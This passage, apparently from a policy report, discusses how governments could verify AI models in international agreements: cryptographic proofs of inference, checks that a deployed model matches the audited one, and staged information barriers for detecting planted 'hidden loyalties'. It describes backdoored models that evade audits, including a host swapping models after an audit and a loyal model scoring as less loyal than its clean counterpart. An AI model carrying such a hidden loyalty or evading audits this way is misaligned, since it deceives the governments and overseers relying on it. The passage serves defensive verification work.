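| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, after about half an hour to commit to the weights | Yes |

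Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, so proofs for a million conversations of that length would cost about $64,000, which any government could afford. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, meaning its proofs can reveal information about the model, and Solberg warns that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve avoids this leak, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token, the most likely one to come next, and auditors usually want to check whole answers. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

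In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) claims to prove answers from commercial services without changing how they run their models. One proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Song also says the argument that this version reveals nothing is still incomplete.

Sable and FlashProve both work with whole numbers, while AI chips mostly use rounded fractions, so the developer has to convert the model. After Solberg converted a 32-billion-weight model, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Its score on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%, but a hidden loyalty might depend on the cases where the two models differ. The host would have to deploy the converted model for the audit to cover what people use.

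Proofs also reveal the inspecting party's questions to the host, because the host's computers have to process them. The host could not change its answers in that audit, since it had already committed to the weights, but it would know the questions next time.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

A host can pass an honest audit and then deploy a different model. Enclaves offer one check. Schnabl and colleagues designed theirs to send users a signed statement with each reply, confirming that the reply came from the audited model. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this kind of matching between audited and deployed models was one to four years away. The check would again depend on the signing keys.

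Users could also ask for proofs. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer, so a host could hardly prove every reply, but users could choose some at random after receiving them. If the host used a different model for 1% of replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. If it used the other model only for one foreign ministry, random checks across all users would almost certainly miss it, so the ministry would do better to check the replies it receives.

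An easier method is to repeat the audit's tests through the model's public service and compare the scores, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. This would expose a deployed model whose abilities clearly differ from those of the audited one. But if the deployed copy differs only in a loyalty that rarely affects its behavior, its scores will look the same.

Developers also tend to change a model between the outside tests and its release. Scher and Thiergart propose tamper-resistant records that limit how much the model may change. The limit would have to be very tight, since brief extra training can plant a loyalty in the model.

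None of these methods covers a model that the host runs secretly elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that monitored data centres reveal nothing about unmonitored ones, just as New START's inspectors could learn little about missiles that Russia had never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 20 possible checks, including sensors on AI chips that would help account for how the chips are used. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a last resort for governments that trust no such monitoring, which is to switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the power is off.

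The problem is easier if both governments want to rely on the same model, for example to analyse monitoring data under a treaty. They could leave the audited copy in the sealed machine and use it there.

### When a yes-or-no answer hides the evidence

An information barrier for plutonium can show a green or red light because both sides know beforehand what they are measuring. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty in a model may not know what it looks like. In one of Lamerton and Roger's automated tests, the smallest loyal model scored as less loyal than its untampered counterpart. A barrier with its threshold set between the two scores would have passed the loyal model and failed the untampered one. Someone reading the conversations could have noticed that the untampered model encouraged extremists of all sorts.

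The two sides could agree to disclose more in stages. The machine might first release only whether any test had raised an alarm. If one had, it would release the test's subject and score, then run an agreed follow-up, such as the same questions with other politicians' names. If the follow-up confirmed the result, inspectors could read 20 of the conversations. The INF Treaty had a simple version of this, requiring the host to open the canister if the neutron reading was too far from the benchmark.

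The follow-up test matters because even innocent models will trigger false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 1% false alarm rate, an innocent model has an 18% chance of triggering at least one. If the machine must confirm each alarm with fresh questions, also with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of a confirmed false alarm falls to about 0.2%. The host can then agree in advance to open the conversations after a confirmed alarm, because an honest host will rarely have to.

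Twenty conversations of 1,000 words each would come to about 120,000 bytes, roughly one part in 8 million of a terabyte of weights. The host would therefore have little reason to fear that they would leak the weights, but they might reveal a weakness in the model or something about its training. If the host asked to black out such passages, the inspecting party would suspect it of hiding evidence. As a compromise, the machine could encrypt all the conversations with a key split between the two governments. They could then keep the conversations after wiping the machine but read them only together, although the host could still refuse to supply its half of the key.

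Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two governments jointly build an AI "evaluations bot" to run open-ended tests inside the barrier. It could follow up on odd answers as a human auditor would, and report only its conclusions. The two sides could then wipe the machine, erasing everything the bot had learned, which they couldn't do with a human inspector. But both governments would first have to be satisfied that the bot had no hidden loyalty. They might start from an open model, which would probably be less capable, but its weights wouldn't be secret, so each side could examine them for as long as it liked.
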